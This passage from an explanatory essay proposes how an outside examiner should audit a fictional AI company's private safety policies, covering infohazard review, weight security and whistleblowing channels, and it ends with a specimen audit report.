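Brandt can estimate an examiner's reliability only if the report includes details such as sample sizes and the number of exceptions. The six signatories of the White House accord should each hire an auditor by 31 December, but none of the five commitments Stan lists covers what the auditor must report. Researchers have made two detailed proposals for outside reviews of AI companies, and an examiner at Larkfield could borrow from both.

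### Three sizes of compliance review

Homewood and colleagues wrote their proposal for published safety frameworks, but most of it would also work for a private policy. They suggest three approaches, which a company can combine.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
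| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | The same, plus internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | The same, plus observation of staff at work, system logs and technical tests |
| Benchmark | The framework's own wording | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result for the public, a summary for key outsiders | A summary for the public, detailed results for key outsiders |
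| Response to breaches | No delay to any work | Delay certain work until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay certain work until the company complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The accountants and the evaluation firms make up for each other's weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four high on compliance work and handling secrets but low on AI expertise, and firms such as METR high on AI expertise but low on compliance work.

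A list of controls turns a broad promise into specific measures a reviewer can check. In the paper's example, a company wants its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) to stay accurate after release, so it adopts five controls, such as appointing two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing threats every quarter. The reviewer tests a random selection. Larkfield's two-reviewer rule is already specific enough to test, but a promise to "keep dangerous findings contained" would need a list of controls like this one.

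Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious approach in a first review. The minimalist approach is cheap and unlikely to cause a leak, but it would be nearly useless to Brandt. A reviewer could learn from charts and minutes that Larkfield had appointed two people to check dangerous findings, but not whether they had checked any. Larkfield also wouldn't have to publish the result. The more ambitious approach would suit Brandt better because her agency, as a customer, could ask for the summary. Anyone else would see only the overall result.

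The choices also depend on one another. Hiring an evaluation firm adds little if it will only read organisation charts, and a detailed list of controls is of little use if the reviewer can't see the records needed to test them.

### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor assumes |
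|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Usually a few weeks | Versions of one AI system and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Key systems, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
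| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The hardware supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They call AAL-3 at least "very difficult" today and AAL-4 infeasible. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

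The paper's sample conclusions show how much the lower levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brandt needs the second kind of finding, because an AAL-1 auditor can't detect a gap between Larkfield's documents and what its staff do. An auditor attesting to Larkfield's three policies should therefore have at least AAL-2 access to records and staff. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic roughly matched AAL-2 in length and depth, though METR was answering a narrower question.

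"Limited assurance" is both the name of AAL-1 and the accountants' term for their weaker kind of conclusion, but the two scales have different rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professional standards wouldn't count AAL-1 work as an audit. A report that uses either scale should name it.

More practice would help settle what each level requires. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes plans for his institute to run pilot audits. The institute doesn't aim to become the regular auditor.

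### How much should the examiner see?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, describes three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): checking how a company ran its own tests, testing the same safety claims by different methods, and providing expertise the company lacks. The forum says assessors can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. The report covers models and their safeguards, but not broader auditing or regulatory compliance.

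At Larkfield, an examiner would check the company's work by comparing sign-offs with release dates, and would use a different method by asking other biologists to repeat the reviewers' decisions. Lending expertise is also useful, but it conflicts with the other two roles. A biologist who helped Larkfield classify its findings in March shouldn't judge those classifications in December.

The forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access and be free to widen their inquiry in response to what they find. The forum's rule would reduce leaks, but it would work badly if the company decided what was necessary. To find a dangerous result that nobody registered, an examiner has to search records that Larkfield didn't consider relevant. A sensible compromise would let the examiner choose which records to open and let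 Larkfield decide where the examiner reads them and who supervises.

### What the examiner measured and did

The report should begin by stating the public criteria in full. For Larkfield, these would be the rules in its published policy summary. The report should also identify the private policy by version number, date and fingerprint. If the policy changed during the year, the report should give the results for each version separately.

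The report's scope section should list every place where the company keeps what the policy protects, including any that the examiner left out. Brundage and colleagues want a reason for each exclusion, such as a lack of resources or a refusal of access. Readers need the reason because a refusal is far more worrying than a tight budget. Desai describes a developer that disputes an unwelcome finding and then pushes to narrow the scope. To expose this, the report should state the scope agreed at the start, each later change, and who asked for it.

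Besides the start and end dates of the period, Brandt needs to know when the examiner finished testing and when the report came out. A long gap between the end of testing and the report may mean that the company spent months disputing the findings.

The report should list the access that the examiner requested and Larkfield refused. If a company refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. The rule is sound because a company that could refuse without consequence would refuse whenever its records were bad.

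For each test, Brandt needs to know how many cases there were, how many the examiner checked, how the examiner chose them, what counted as a pass, and how many failed. The examiner should set the method and the pass mark before opening any files. Brundage and colleagues recommend this because an auditor who has already seen the results may be tempted to adjust the test to fit them.

The report should describe each exception in enough detail for readers to judge how serious it was. "Two missing sign-offs" could refer to two harmless results or two recipes for a weapon, so the report should give the danger class of each finding, how far it spread and what the company has done since. Larkfield should be able to correct factual errors in the draft, but the final version should include Larkfield's objections and the examiner's answers.

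### Separate opinions on compliance and adequacy

A reader who sees one favourable sentence may assume that Larkfield has a strong policy and that staff follow it. The report should therefore give a separate opinion on each.

The compliance opinion can follow the accountants' rules, because the two-reviewer rule is definite enough to test. An adequacy opinion is harder to give, because no accepted standard defines how many reviewers are enough. The examiner's biologists should offer it as expert judgement, without an assurance level, and publish their reasoning and any disagreements among them. For the security policy, the examiner could go further and report whether the text meets a public protection standard.

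The people who give these opinions should sign them by name. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings.

### Who wrote it, who reads it and when it expires

The section on conflicts of interest should state who chose the examiner, who paid, what other work the examiner does for Larkfield, and whether anyone on the team owns shares in Larkfield or recently worked there. Larkfield should also have to disclose every other examiner it hired for the same policy and period. Otherwise, it could hire five examiners and show Brandt only the most favorable report.

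A redaction statement like METR's should follow.

New evidence, such as a second register produced by a whistleblower, may show that an opinion on last year was wrong. The opinion may also remain correct about last year but become a poor guide to the present, for instance if Larkfield drops the second reviewer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions on which a conclusion rests and to downgrade it if one changes. They acknowledge that there is no agreement in AI on how big a change should trigger a downgrade. Larkfield's examiner could avoid most of that problem by naming specific triggering events in advance, and could post the report's current status on a public web page.

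Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would attest that it was fair. The public version should name the recipients of the full text and the person who must act on it, since PwC's finding about Facebook's partners reached a regulator but stayed out of public view for years.

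### Testing infohazard review

Sign-off dates show only whether two people approved a release. A blind re-review would test whether their judgement was sound. The examiner would pick twenty of the year's decisions and give two outside biologists the papers Larkfield's reviewers had at the time, with the decisions removed. The biologists would decide independently whether each finding should have stayed within the team.

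The rate of agreement can look better than it is. Suppose Larkfield approved wider sharing in 16 of the 20 cases and one of the outside biologists would also have approved 16, though not exactly the same ones. Even if both had chosen at random, they would be expected to agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

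If they agreed in 18 cases, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The examiner should also calculate kappa between the two outside biologists. If the biologists disagree with each other as often as with Larkfield, the cases may simply be hard.

Which way each disagreement went matters more than how many there were. If Larkfield kept a harmless finding secret, it slowed some research, but if it shared a finding that both outsiders would have restricted, Brandt should want to know how many people saw it.

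The re-review covers only findings that someone registered. To look for unregistered ones, the examiner should start with what left the research teams: papers, talks, published code, files sent to outside partners and messages to large internal mailing lists. A biologist who hasn't seen the register would read a random sample of these and mark anything that should have gone to review. The examiner would then check whether the marked items are in the register. This could find a dangerous result that a researcher emailed to forty colleagues, but not one shared only in conversation.

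### Testing security

Larkfield should first state which attackers it claims to stop, using a public standard such as a level on RAND's five-level scale. The examiner would then hire professional attackers who had no role in building the company's defences.

The team should try to get a decoy file out of the company, not the real weights. Larkfield could place a decoy of the same size beside each copy of the weights, including the one on the research cluster. Using large decoys would also test whether anyone responds to the alarm for unusually large transfers. The team should make one attempt from the open internet and another from an ordinary employee's account. One executive and one board member would know about the exercise so that they could stop it in an emergency, but the security staff would not.

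A successful theft is strong evidence that Larkfield falls short of the standard, if the team had no more help than the standard allows. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that Larkfield meets it. Suppose the team would succeed 70% of the time against inadequate defences and 10% of the time against adequate ones. If Brandt initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the defences are adequate, a failed attempt should raise that to about 82%, and a successful one should lower it to about 18%.

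The real figures depend heavily on the team's skill, time and budget. Four people working for six weeks can't imitate a foreign intelligence service. The public report should therefore give the size of the team, the length of the test, the starting points, and how long the defenders took to notice the team. It should leave out the route that worked, at least until Larkfield has closed it.

### Testing noncompliance reporting

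The compliance officer's files contain only the reports that the officer kept. To check whether reports go missing, the examiner would, with the board chair's permission, send five invented ones through different channels over the year and record whether each one reached the log, how long the answer took, and whether anyone tried to identify the sender.

An invented report could do harm, so it must not accuse a real person. It might claim that a contractor's account stayed open after the contract ended. The examiner would reveal the test before anyone spent much time investigating. Larkfield should also forbid staff to close any report because they suspect it is a test, since they could dismiss a genuine warning.

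Five planted reports can reveal a broken channel but can't prove that it is reliable. An officer who ignores one report in five will still answer all five planted ones about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The examiner therefore also needs to interview staff away from the office. The examiner should choose the names at random from the payroll and add some people who recently left. The most useful question is whether the person ever had a concern and kept it to themselves.

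The examiner would then trace each concern that someone did raise, from the first message to the end. They would check when the officer replied, who investigated, what that person concluded, and whether the company fixed the problem. An officer can mark a case "closed" when nothing has changed, so if an employee reported that nobody had rechecked the access list, the examiner should look for evidence that someone later did. They should also find out whether the employee still had the same job a year later.

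### A specimen report

The following public report covers Larkfield's infohazard policy. Marlpit Assurance, the examiner, is fictional too.

> **Independent report on Larkfield's infohazard policy, 1 January to 31 December**
>
> **Compliance opinion (reasonable assurance).** Except for the three exceptions below, Larkfield complied in all material respects with the rules in its published summary, printed in the appendix. The summary fairly describes version 4 of the private policy, which was in force all year. Its fingerprint is in the appendix.
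>
> **Scope limit.** We did not examine the outside laboratory that holds nine of Larkfield's sixty registered findings. Larkfield's contract with the laboratory gives us no right to enter. We have no opinion on how the laboratory protects them.
>
> **Access.** We asked for researchers' messages to Larkfield's lawyers. Larkfield refused, citing legal privilege. We received everything else we requested.
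>
> **Tests and exceptions.** We checked all sixty registered findings. Two left the team with one sign-off instead of two, both in March, when the outside reviewer was on leave. One was in the most dangerous class, and eleven employees saw it. Larkfield has since appointed a deputy reviewer.
>
> We also read a random 50 of the year's 214 papers, talks and other releases. Four needed review and three had received it. The fourth was a conference talk. If our sample is typical, about four releases bypassed review during the year.
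>
> Two outside biologists repeated twenty decisions without seeing the originals. Both would have restricted one finding that Larkfield shared with all staff.
>
> **Adequacy (expert judgement, no assurance).** Our biologists think the policy, if followed, would prevent most accidental leaks. It would not stop a researcher who meant to leak a finding. One of them considers the private list of dangerous subjects too short. Their reasons are in the appendix.
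>
> **Independence.** Larkfield's customers chose us. Larkfield pays a fixed fee and cannot cancel our contract because of our findings. We do no other work for it, and it hired no other examiner for this policy and period.
>
> **Redactions.** Larkfield could remove details of dangerous findings. It removed the subject of the conference talk. Our opinions do not depend on that detail.
>
> **Expiry.** Do not use this report as a guide to current practice if Larkfield changes the policy or opens a new biology laboratory. We will withdraw it if we learn that the register we tested was false.
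>
> **Full report.** Larkfield's board and the state regulator received it on 1 March. The chair of the board's safety committee must answer each exception by 1 June.
>
> *Signed by the lead examiner and both biologists, 8 March. Testing ended on 12 February.*

Marlpit qualified its opinion over two missing sign-offs out of sixty because one of the findings was in the most dangerous class. The conference talk might trouble Brandt more, because Larkfield can't take back what it told an audience. She could also ask about the laboratory before her agency shares any outbreak data. She couldn't have raised either point if Marlpit had published only its opinion.

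### Cost, leaks, silence and box-ticking

Homewood and colleagues point out that reviews require fees and take up the time of managers, lawyers and researchers. Some of the money and time required is the same however small the review is, which is hard on small companies. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, and having an internal team find and fix the obvious problems before the review starts.

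Some of the most informative tests are fairly cheap. If two biologists re-review twenty decisions and each spends three hours per decision, the work takes 120 hours and costs $36,000 at $300 an hour. Attack testing would probably cost much more, so a small company might do it every other year and publish the date of the last test.

The examiner also takes a financial risk, because a company could sue over a report that drove away its customers. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will turn down the riskiest clients for this reason. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

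An outside reviewer is one more person who could steal or accidentally leak a secret. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In their account of the Capital One breach, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access the bank's data.

Larkfield could vet the examiners as it vets its own staff, have them read sensitive files in a supervised room, and log every file they open. Most of the tests need only dates and names, so an examiner can do them without reading a dangerous finding. The main exception is the blind re-review, but Larkfield could divide the twenty cases by subject and assign a different pair of biologists to each subject, so that nobody sees them all. Some risk would remain, and Larkfield might reasonably refuse to share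 a few findings, in which case the report would list the refusals.

Employees may hide problems because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what staff may tell the reviewer. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, which seems unwise here. Staff would share a bonus for a clean report, and Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward.

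A survey method called randomised response offers stronger protection. Each employee privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands on heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether they have ever hidden a safety concern. Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" came from the coin, but the examiner can estimate how many employees have hidden a concern. If 540 of 1,000 employees answer "yes", about 500 of those answers came from the coin. The other 40 came from the roughly 500 employees who answered truthfully, so roughly 8% of all staff have hidden a concern. The margin of error is about six percentage points. In a company of 100 people it would be about twenty, which is too wide to be useful.

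Once a company knows what the examiner counts, it may improve the count without reducing the danger. If the examiner counts signatures, Larkfield will make sure every form has two. Blind re-review is harder to game, but reviewers could respond by restricting everything, which would keep useful results from people who work on vaccines. The examiner should therefore report needless restrictions as well as risky approvals.

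Vague commitments make box-ticking easier because almost any behaviour satisfies them. Homewood and colleagues propose that reviewers list the commitments that were too vague to test, and that companies replace optional clauses with conditional requirements. Larkfield could change "researchers may consult an outside specialist" to "researchers must consult an outside specialist if the finding concerns a listed pathogen".

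Staff may also behave better when they know a review is coming. Homewood and colleagues suggest that events such as a model release or a serious incident could trigger reviews. Larkfield could add such reviews to its yearly examination, and the planted reports would arrive without warning. Brundage and colleagues advise keeping an audit's goals stable while its methods change with the technology. Larkfield's examiner could repeat a few tests every year so that Brandt can compare the results. The examiner could replace the other tests before staff learn to prepare for them.
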